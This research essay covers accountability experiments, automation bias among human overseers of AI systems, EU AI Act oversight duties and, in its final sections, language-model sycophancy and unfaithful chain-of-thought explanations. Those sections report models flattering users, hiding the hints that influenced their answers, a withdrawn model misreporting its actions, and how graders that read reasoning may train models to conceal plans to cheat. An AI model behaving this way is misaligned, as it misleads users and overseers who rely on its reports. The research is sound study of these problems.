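Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, reported that accountability reduced loss aversion and attributed this to the extra mental effort people make when they are accountable. In their third experiment, Rollwage and colleagues closely matched Vieider's materials, procedure and instructions, with almost twice as many participants, but found no reduction.

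A non-significant result could just mean that an experiment was too small, so they also ran a Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here the hypotheses were that accountability has no effect and that it has some. They describe the evidence for no effect as "substantial", which conventionally means that the data are between 3 and 10 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. Someone who began by thinking both equally likely should then put the chance of no effect between 75% and 91%. A reader who started out confident in Vieider's result could still reasonably believe it.

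The other clear failure is the attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues to reproduce Simonson and Staw's result on escalating commitment. Three of the researchers, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and Häusser, worked on both projects, so the two failures are not independent evidence. If this group's method of making participants feel accountable is too weak, it could have affected both projects. The extra pressure they applied in their second escalation experiment makes this less likely.

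The researchers who reported the two original findings said that accountability corrects the errors involved by making people think harder or examine their decisions more evenly. The findings' failure to replicate is therefore a reason to doubt more than those two effects. It is weaker evidence about overattribution or first impressions, which are different errors that these experiments did not measure.

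A large experiment that finds no effect can still show how big the effect could be at most. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* tested several ways to stop people from favouring attractive candidates. In the first comparison, with about 1,000 participants, the bias was 0.03 standard deviations larger with an accountability instruction, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.09 to an increase of 0.16. In the second, with over 700, the change was 0.004, with an interval from a reduction of 0.14 to an increase of 0.15. The instruction also did not make participants better at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones.

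Among the same participants, those who made an implementation intention, a specific plan for what to do when a situation arises, reduced their bias by 0.24 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.19 in the second. Making people wait before deciding did not significantly reduce the bias, but it helped them distinguish between candidates. Perhaps the participants who had to justify themselves did not know that attractiveness was influencing them, and so did not correct for it. With a plan, people know which influence to watch for, as they did in the experiments where warnings about self-interest worked.

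### The result for unknown audiences

None of these replications tested whether an audience with unknown views makes people think in more complex ways. A brief search found no direct replication of the 1989 experiment. Psychologists have checked many other results; the FLoRA Replication Atlas pairs more than 4,400 original findings with later attempts to repeat them.

The problems described above threaten this finding somewhat less because Tetlock obtained it twice, and because in 1989 the difference between people facing an audience with unknown views and people with no audience was about twice what groups of that size needed for significance. Comparisons with audiences whose views were known better isolate the effect of unknown views, but they showed smaller differences. If the true difference between an audience with unknown views and a conservative one is half a standard deviation, as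 the 1989 results suggest, an experiment with groups of 41 would detect it only about three times in five.

A replication would not be expensive. It needs three groups of people who write down their thoughts before stating a position. One group would expect a partner whose views are unknown, another would expect a liberal, and the third would expect a conservative. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 63 people per group. If the published figure is twice the true one, the study would need about 250 per group, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The coders scoring the texts should not know which partner each writer expected. The researchers should also recruit enough conservatives to tell whether conservative arguments raise complexity scores only because they were rare in the original sample.

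Running the study online would be cheaper, but participants might doubt that anyone was going to call them, as they may have done in the self-interest studies. If the researchers found no effect, they would not know whether accountability to an audience with unknown views had failed to change people's thinking or whether participants had not believed the audience existed.

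## Human overseers who must justify following or overriding an AI system

Suppose a benefits officer must decide whether to suspend a claimant's payments because of a possible overpayment. A computer system gives the claim a risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends suspension, but the file contains a payslip that may explain the discrepancy. The officer can follow or override the recommendation, and a supervisor may later ask her why.

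The caseworker doesn't know what the supervisor would think of this claimant, but she can guess what he will accept. The agency chose the system and prints its score at the top of every file. If she suspends an innocent claimant, she can point to the score, but if she overrides the score and the claimant turns out to have cheated, she will have to explain why she trusted a payslip over the agency's system. The recommendation can therefore work like an audience's known view, even if nobody at the agency has an opinion about the case. In the earlier model of conformity, the recommendation would be a hint about what the evaluator believes.

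An overseer may follow an AI system's advice because it is usually right, which is a good reason. A researcher who wants to know whether accountability helps therefore has to measure both how often overseers follow correct advice and how often they override incorrect advice. A rule that makes overseers more obedient will raise the first rate and lower the second.

### Errors people make with automated aids

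Automation bias means relying on a machine without adequate checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Psychologists call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. The officer makes a commission error if she suspends the payments without looking at a payslip that explains everything. She makes an omission error if she overlooks an obvious fraud because the score was low.

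In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students did a simulated flight task on a computer. They steered towards a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

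The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student avoided this error every time, and 23% made it all six times.

Students followed the aid's mistakes even though they estimated that it was right only about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time. Excessive faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain these results well. The aid caused a new kind of mistake but improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

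These students showed automation bias with no supervisor to please, so the bias does not require conformity. Someone may follow a wrong recommendation because checking takes effort, because she thinks the machine is more accurate than she is, or because she expects she can blame it. Accountability could make her more willing to check, but it could also give her more reason to follow the machine so that she can blame it.

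### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit. This makes sense because an officer judged only on how many claims she closes has an incentive to accept recommendations quickly.

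Results with trained professionals were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this comparison doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more.

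Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough either. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports a personnel selection experiment in which some participants were told that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. In the first task, the participants told they were responsible clicked on the detailed second-level information 14.5 times on average, close to the control group's 12.5. Those told about errors clicked 22.1 times. The groups had only about 30 people each, and individuals varied widely, so the averages are imprecise. The pattern resembles the results on self-interest and attractiveness, in which telling people what to look for sometimes helped when accountability did not.

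Paying for accuracy has also had a limited effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer and the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without payment for accuracy, participants who had access to the AI answered more questions but were correct only about a third as often as those without it. When paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately, but they were still much less willing to withhold an answer than people who had no AI. Participants were not asked to explain their answers, so the experiments do not show how having to do so would have affected them.

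*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that another kind of pressure, the pressure to perform well, sometimes improved people's use of AI advice and sometimes worsened it.

### Reasons required only for overrides

An agency that trusts its AI system may ask an officer for reasons only when she disagrees with it. This looks efficient because the agency collects explanations only for the unusual decisions.

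Research on this question predates modern AI, with Ashton studying justification together with a mechanical aid in 1992. *The effect of justification type on agreement with a decision aid* (Jones, Brown and Wheeler, 2001) compared participants who never had to give reasons, those who had to justify every decision, and those who had to justify only disagreement with the aid. Requiring justification only for disagreement increased agreement with the aid in all conditions, and there was partial evidence that it led to better decisions than requiring justification for everything. Jones and colleagues recommended it as an inexpensive way for managers to give a decision aid more influence.

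A simple calculation shows why the rule might do this, and when it would help. The numbers are invented. Let q be the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. A correct decision is worth B minutes of work to her, an override takes o minutes to justify, and following the recommendation takes f minutes. She overrides if

q > 1/2 + (o − f) / (2B)

If she never has to give reasons, o and f are both zero, and she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Suppose B is 25 and an override takes 10 minutes to justify. If only overrides need reasons, she overrides only when she is more than 70% sure the recommendation is wrong.

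In this example, she reviews 100 claims. She thinks the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong in 70 of them, a 60% chance in 20 and an 80% chance in the other 10. In the first two rows of the table, her estimates are all accurate. In the last two, she overestimates the chance of error in the group of 20, where the recommendation is wrong only 40% of the time.

| Officer's doubts | Reasons required | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
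|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Never | 63 of 73 | 20 of 27 | 83 |
| Accurate | For overrides | 71 of 73 | 8 of 27 | 79 |
| Exaggerated | Never | 63 of 77 | 16 of 23 | 79 |
| Exaggerated | For overrides | 75 of 77 | 8 of 23 | 83 |

In both cases the rule makes her follow the system's advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. This improves her decisions only if she was overriding too often before. If agreement rises after an agency introduces the rule, the agency cannot tell from that alone whether its officers have stopped making bad overrides or good ones.

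The calculation leaves out blame, which probably matters more than ten minutes of typing. A written override puts the officer's name on the decision. If the claimant turns out to have cheated, the agency has a document in which she argued for paying him, but no such document from the colleague who followed a wrong score. The rule also does nothing about claims she never examines. She can't doubt a recommendation if she hasn't seen the payslip that contradicts it, and she faces no penalty for agreeing without looking.

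### Kentucky's pretrial release rules

Kentucky has used a similar rule for a decision with much higher stakes. Under a 2011 law, judges must consider a risk assessment when deciding whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. The default for defendants at low or moderate risk is release without money bail, and judges must give a reason for departing from it.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but raised the release rate only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommended default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level. Having to give a reason evidently did not stop judges from overriding the default, or make them do so equally often for similar defendants.

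This looks at odds with the higher agreement that Jones and colleagues found, but giving a reason may have taken much less effort in Kentucky. If a judge can satisfy the rule with the words "flight risk", overriding takes her a few seconds. Judges also have a strong incentive to avoid the default, because the news covers released defendants who commit violent crimes but not detained defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. The recommendation gives a judge some protection when a release goes wrong, but apparently not enough to outweigh this incentive in many cases.

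Kentucky introduced the compulsory assessment, the default and the requirement to give reasons together, so its results cannot isolate the effect of requiring reasons. A state could measure that effect by keeping the assessment and the default in every county and requiring reasons only in randomly chosen ones.

Judges' responses may also change with experience. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models several ways this could happen. A judge may rely on recommendations more as she sees them in a larger share of her cases, and less as she sees more of them turn out wrong. She may also follow them less if the system labels more defendants high-risk than she can detain. These are modelling assumptions rather than measurements, but they suggest that a trial lasting a few weeks may poorly predict how overseers will behave after two years.

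### Reasons for every decision

If the officer has to explain every decision, and both explanations take ten minutes, overriding takes no extra time and her threshold in the calculation above goes back to 50%. But following the system is usually easier to explain. If "high risk score, unexplained income" takes two minutes and an override still takes ten, she needs to be 66% sure before she overrides, almost as sure as when only overrides needed reasons.

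In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, having to justify every decision improved performance when participants had no aid. When they had one, the requirement neither improved their performance nor increased their agreement with the aid. Since agreement didn't rise, following the aid was perhaps no easier to justify than overriding it in that task. The requirement may have helped only participants without an aid because they had to build a justification from the evidence, while those with an aid could build it around the recommendation.

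Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed what users see instead of requiring them to write reasons, but they help show what such a requirement would have to correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often participants followed correct AI advice or overrode incorrect advice. The group that saw only a single overall recommendation did so in 61.8% of trials. The rate was 63.1% for a group that also saw separate advice based on each type of input, 63.9% for a group that also saw explanations, and 66.9% for a group that saw both.

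Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. If the four groups were about the same size, the published figures imply this breakdown of all trials.

| Participant's choice | AI was correct | AI was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | About 54% | About 15% |
| Overrode the advice | 20.8% | 9.7% |

The AI was right about 75% of the time. Participants overrode roughly 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. They would have been right more often if they had always followed the advice. The researchers found that the four groups differed in how often they followed the advice but not in how well they told good advice from bad. For these participants, a rule that discouraged overrides would probably have raised accuracy, but it would also have left them with even less to contribute as overseers.

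Asking users questions may work better than giving them extra information. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs and measured reliance on correct and incorrect suggestions separately. Detailed explanations of the AI's reasoning did not noticeably change how much users relied on it, and asking users to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. Questions from the system about the decision made users significantly more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones, though they still tended to follow some incorrect ones.

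This is the recent result that comes closest to testing justification. A question such as "What in the file supports suspension?" directs the officer to the evidence, where she would also look if she expected a reviewer to ask it. But nobody was going to judge the users' answers, so the benefit may come from the questions and not from accountability. An experimenter could separate the two by asking everyone the same questions and telling only half of the users that a reviewer would discuss their answers with them.

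### A provisional judgment before the score appears

The agency could hide the score until the officer has read the file and recorded what she would do. She would then see the payslip before she had any reason to explain it away. This design follows from the earlier findings on timing.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether it matters if people judge before or after receiving AI support, using a task based on RisCanvi, a system used in Spain. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged whether several defendants were guilty, with help from an AI system that gave them wrong assessments. The incorrect support made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they received it before judging for themselves. Because the study examined how people respond to errors, these results do not show whether judging first also makes people reject correct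 advice.

An officer who has recorded "pay" and has to defend that first answer may turn to defensive bolstering, treating a high score as an attack on her judgment and looking for reasons to dismiss it. The agency could reduce this risk by telling her that the first answer is provisional and that a reviewer will question only the final one. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with an AI system.

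Recording an officer's judgment before she sees the system's recommendation lets the agency measure how much the recommendation influences her. Suppose her first judgment matches the recommendation in 80 claims out of 100, and she switches to the recommendation in 12 of the other 20. Her final decisions will agree with the system 92% of the time. If the agency sees only that figure, it can't distinguish her from an officer who agreed with the system in 92 cases before seeing its recommendations, or from one who didn't read the files.

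Some researchers have gone further by having a person and an AI system judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. They compared this procedure with giving people AI advice in the usual way on 10 datasets, which included medical diagnoses and judgments about misinformation, and it did better on all 10. They attribute the advantage to people's poor ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, which makes the first person's independent judgment more useful than her opinion of the AI's. In the benefits office, the second officer would be needed only for the 20 disputed claims. This design improves decisions without asking anyone for reasons, so an agency should compare any justification rule with it before assuming that giving reasons is the best use of its officers' time.

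### A reviewer whose view of the system is unknown

In the fourth design, the officer sees the score at the start but expects to discuss her decision with a reviewer. She doesn't know whether he trusts the system. He might ask why she ignored the score, or why she suspended a family's income because of it. Tetlock's theory predicts that she will look for weaknesses in both the score and her own first impression, so she should catch more of the system's errors without rejecting more of its correct advice.

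An agency would find it hard to keep officers unsure of what their reviewers prefer. It paid for the system, so officers will assume that its managers want them to use it. A reviewer from outside the agency might be more credible, as long as he questions decisions to follow the score as often as decisions to override it. If he asks only about overrides, officers will soon work out that he prefers them to follow the score.

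The reviewer may have the same weakness as the officer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they believed the score came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A reviewer of benefit decisions should therefore form his own view of the file before seeing the score. Otherwise, he may approve unjustified suspensions.

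People may also follow a system selectively. In a survey experiment, Dutch participants tended to adopt algorithmic advice when it matched their stereotypes. The researchers proposed to test whether holding people accountable before they decide would weaken this tendency. A separate registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for products, and the researchers vary participants' trust in an AI tool and their accountability for its errors. Neither design is described as varying what participants know about a reviewer's opinion of the system, so the central prediction about unknown audiences remains untested for AI advice.

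### Delay and stock phrases

Writing reasons takes time. If the officer handles 40 claims a day and spends ten minutes justifying each decision, she will need nearly seven hours for the justifications alone. She will shorten them, and may soon paste "score consistent with file" into every form. This could be worse than requiring no reasons, because the agency would have a full set of reasons to show a court or a journalist but little evidence that anyone had read the files.

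The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that human oversight in government can shrink to a "procedural checkpoint". It recommends checking whether staff have enough time to examine a case, still notice the system's failures after long exposure to it, and can override it in practice.

There is little direct evidence about how large the delay would be or how often people resort to stock phrases. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists making decisions with AI suggestions and found that an extra confirmation step added only a small delay. But real clinicians may behave differently, and confirming a choice takes much less time than writing reasons for it. The step also increased acceptance of the AI's suggestions, which would be harmful if the suggestions were wrong.

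The objection is strongest against requiring written reasons for every case. The agency could instead tell each officer that a reviewer will pick two of her 40 claims that day at random and discuss them with her in person. At ten minutes each, the discussions would take 20 minutes, and she would not know while reading a file whether it would be picked. She might decide a one-in-twenty chance isn't worth preparing for, so the agency would need to try different rates.

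The agency could also test whether officers' written reasons reflect the evidence. It could mix in old claims where it knows the AI's score was wrong and one document in the file proves it. Officers who examine the evidence should mention that document. If they follow the score and write their usual sentence, the requirement to give reasons is adding paperwork without making them examine the evidence.

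### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but it does not require overseers to record why they followed or overrode a system.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The officer must therefore have the power to override the score. Neither article specifies whether she must justify an override, so an agency could adopt any of the four designs.

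*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether this division of responsibility between providers and deployers fits what psychologists know about the causes of automation bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's office, where managers decide how many claims an officer handles and what they will ask her about. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give her more time on each file or require her supervisor to ask why she followed the system as well as why she overrode it.

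Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before this year's amendments, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, as well as fully automated ones. The right does not extend to systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure.

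An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit decisions, those articles will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they will start to apply in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

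Article 86 is not in the postponed sections. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, so on a plain reading claimants can already ask for explanations. But the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is postponed. An agency might argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

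When Article 86 applies, it holds the officer herself only weakly accountable. The claimant asks for an explanation after the decision has been made, when the officer already has a position to defend, and the agency may have a lawyer write the answer. She also knows what the claimant wants to hear. The right to an explanation would be more likely to affect her judgment if the agency told her, before she opened the file, that she would have to write any explanation herself and then discuss it with a reviewer.

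## AI systems that must justify their answers

The benefits agency could require reasons from its computer system as well as from its officer. Suppose it replaces the risk score with a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to generate more text. For each claim, the model produces a recommendation and a paragraph justifying it. The paragraph will be fluent whatever the recommendation is. The agency needs to know whether asking for reasons makes the recommendations fairer, and whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to them.

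Language models produce text that resembles both conformity and defensive bolstering, but the causes can differ from those in people. A manager may agree with her reviewer partly to avoid an awkward meeting, while a model may agree because its developer rewarded agreement in training. A remedy that works on the manager may therefore not work on the model, so it has to be tested on models directly.

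### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with the views its user has shown, is the counterpart of conformity. *SWAY* (2026) traces controlled tests of sycophancy to Sharma and colleagues (2023), who varied the wording of the prompts they gave models. As in Tetlock's experiments, researchers compare answers to the same question when the audience's view is visible and when it is not.

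In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models received each post first as a story about someone else and then as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a man he disliked at college, tells nobody, and pushes the jury towards a conviction. The juror's conduct was judged highly unethical when he was a stranger, but when he was the user, he was told that it might have been better to disclose the connection.

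The table gives results for three of the models. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Called the narrator wrong when he was a stranger | Share of those verdicts missing when he was the user | Called the user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

Random variation between answers would have produced changes in both directions, but when the narrator was the user, GPT-5 blamed him in only two of the 57 posts where it had originally cleared him. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better or worse.

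The comparison is not quite fair. When the narrator was presented as a stranger, the models were asked to comment on his actions, but when he was the user, they received only the post. Some verdicts may be missing because nobody clearly asked for one. Including the request in both versions would show how many.

Models often withheld a judgment without openly siding with the user, much as the manager might give both employees a three out of five. Information about the user's mood made this worse for most models, with loneliness and distress having the largest effects. On these posts, the information raised Gemini's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points.

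The users in these posts never stated a verdict of their own. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested what happens when they do. One of their cases is a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong. The user then replied with an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), a bare challenge ("Are you sure?") or a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Finally, the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured how much an opposing opinion added to the chance of a changed verdict:

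capitulation = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | user makes a neutral remark)

Measuring the effect of pressure requires a comparison with a neutral remark, because models also change their verdicts without any pressure. Partway through its training, OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, changed its verdict after a neutral remark 46% of the time, almost as often as if the first verdict had not been there. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), which tests moral verdicts about images, counts every change after the user disagrees as sycophantic, so its count can include changes that any second message would have caused.

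After its general training, but before its developers turned it into an assistant, OLMo-3 7B had a capitulation score of 0.54. When the researchers switched the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong", the model's probability of answering "wrong" rose by about 0.84 on average. The model was probably easier to sway than most people in the 1989 experiment.

### How training can reward agreement

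Developers often improve a language model by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues found that preference models could give higher scores to answers that agreed with the user.

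Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and a share p of raters prefer that one. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of this penalty. Under the standard equations for this kind of training, the best-scoring model has

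odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the model agreed half the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 1. If p is 60%, p / (1 − p) is 1.5.

| Penalty β | Odds of agreeing after training | Chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

If 60% of raters prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings can produce a model that almost always agrees. This can happen even if no rater wants flattery, because raters may just find agreeable answers a little more pleasant to read. The model does not have to want approval either. If 60% of raters preferred frank disagreement instead, the same training would make the model disagree 98% of the time.

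Sycophancy also has sources other than human approval. Huang and Cai measured it at 741 points in the training of 30 open models and found that most of the models were sycophantic before any training on preferences. One version of K2-Horizon already capitulated at the earliest point they could measure. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers added text containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until the developers trained the model on example answers, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

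Training after the general stage changed capitulation by a median of only 0.11, in either direction. It had more effect on which questions a model gave way on. Two models with the same base model but different final training gave way on different moral questions, even when their average scores were similar. An agency that tests one model for sycophancy therefore can't assume that a related model will give way on the same questions.

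### When the prompt does not reveal the reviewer's views

Leaving out the user's opinion removes one cause of sycophancy, but it does not recreate Tetlock's unknown audience. Participants who faced that audience expected someone to question them. A model that receives a neutral question is more like his unaccountable group. *SyPS* (2026) compares a neutral request for a verdict with requests in which the user asks for reassurance or says that people around them agree. Another version asks the model to judge independently instead of following the user's view. None of these prompts mentions a reviewer who will examine the model's reasons.

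A brief search found no experiment that told a language model that an evaluator with unstated views would question its reasons. The nearest result comes from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), in which models had to decide how far to trust somebody's reports under three conditions. In the first, nobody scored the model's reliability. In the second, the prompt said its reliability would be scored, but the model was never told which reports were true. In the third, it was told after each round. Announcing scoring without giving feedback made performance considerably worse than not scoring.

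The announcement concerned accuracy rather than reasons, so this was outcome accountability. Human forecasters also seemed to need many rounds of feedback before outcome accountability helped them. But the models failed by ceasing to assess the reporter when prompted to be suspicious, instead of trusting the reporter a little less. A person might do the same to avoid blame, whereas the models may only have been following an instruction too literally.

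It may also be hard to hide an audience's views from a model trained with thousands of raters. The manager does not know what her reviewer thinks and has no long record of his past reactions, but a model's training has already favoured whatever its raters tended to like. Suppose 60% of raters preferred lenient verdicts on padded expense claims, whoever was asking. The calculation above then applies to leniency as it did to agreement, and the model will lean towards lenient verdicts even if the prompt reveals nothing about the user. As in the earlier model of conformity, the evaluator's likely opinion can still be predicted when the actual opinion is hidden.

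Raters' preferences may differ, which would weaken the model's lean toward either side on questions that divide them evenly. The model could still learn that most raters like a certain style of answer, such as one that mentions both sides and ends with a mild conclusion. Such an answer would score well for integrative complexity even if the model had not looked for objections. Tests of models should therefore check whether the verdict changes with facts that ought to be irrelevant, such as whether the user profits from the wrongdoing, rather than rely on how balanced the text looks.

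A sentence in the prompt may be too weak to change what a model learned about evaluators in training. When OpenAI tried to measure whether models pursue whatever they expect a grader to reward, it similarly judged claims in the prompt to be unreliable, because models can treat them as suspect. Its researchers instead train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that imply opposite grader preferences, and compare how the copies behave.

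Researchers could adapt this method to unknown audiences by adding a third copy, trained on documents that describe graders who examine reasons closely and have unpredictable opinions. All three copies should write reasons before they answer, since writing more can change an answer even if no audience is expected. If Tetlock's result carries over, the third copy should show the least bias towards the user. If it only writes longer lists of objections and reaches the same verdicts, it resembles people only superficially.

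### Whether a model's reasons explain its answer

A language model generates text from left to right, so the reasons on the agency's form can influence the recommendation only if they come before it. Many recent models generate a long chain of thought, which is reasoning written out in words, before the answer that the user sees. But a recommendation may still depend on something the chain of thought leaves out.

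Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions and to justify it with arguments about the content, without mentioning the pattern that had influenced their answers.

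In later tests, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied such tests to models that reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), they found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

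Newer work examines a model's reasoning separately from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of answers did. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a wider gap in three models.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
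| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An officer who sees only these models' answers would hardly ever learn that the hint was there. These figures come from keyword searches, which count a text even if it mentions the professor only to dismiss him. More careful methods disagree with each other. In *Lie to Me*, one classifier judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%, and the two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Reasoning was less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule, but the exact rate deserves little weight.

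*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option B, and the arguments it then generates for B might determine the answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but it is less reassuring for the claimant, because sound arguments can still come from a one-sided search.

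Some models seem to settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning for it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research that detected this from the models' internal activity and called it "Reasoning Theater". It outwardly resembles defensive bolstering. But people in the 1989 experiment bolstered their positions only if they expected to defend them, and the research on models does not appear to have varied whether a model would be asked to justify its answer. The models may produce the extra text simply because training has made it a typical part of their answers.

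Asking a model to be unbiased does not reliably make its explanations more faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness by comparing how much each element of a question affected a model's answer with how much the explanation implies it did. It tested three older models with and without a request to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, a method borrowed from Turpin and colleagues. With the request, the faithfulness score went from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o, from 0.62 to 0.64 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.75 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5. The margins of error were wide enough that there may have been no change.

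The problem extends to a model's reports of its own actions. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor. The newspaper, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. An agency that lets a model act on claims should therefore keep its own record of those actions rather than rely on the model's account.

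### Graders that do not see the reasoning

If a model's chain of thought sometimes reveals more than its answer does, developers have a reason to protect it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training its most advanced models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. The guidelines deal with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the model's chain of thought.

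If a grader sees only a model's finished work, leaving a plan to cheat out of the reasoning doesn't raise the score, so the reasoning remains useful evidence. Suppose instead that the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score whenever it finds such a plan. If a model cheats on 10 tasks out of 100 and mentions the plan in 8 of them, its score can rise during training either because it cheats less or because it cheats as often but mentions it less. If the plans then disappear from the reasoning, the developer can't tell which has happened.

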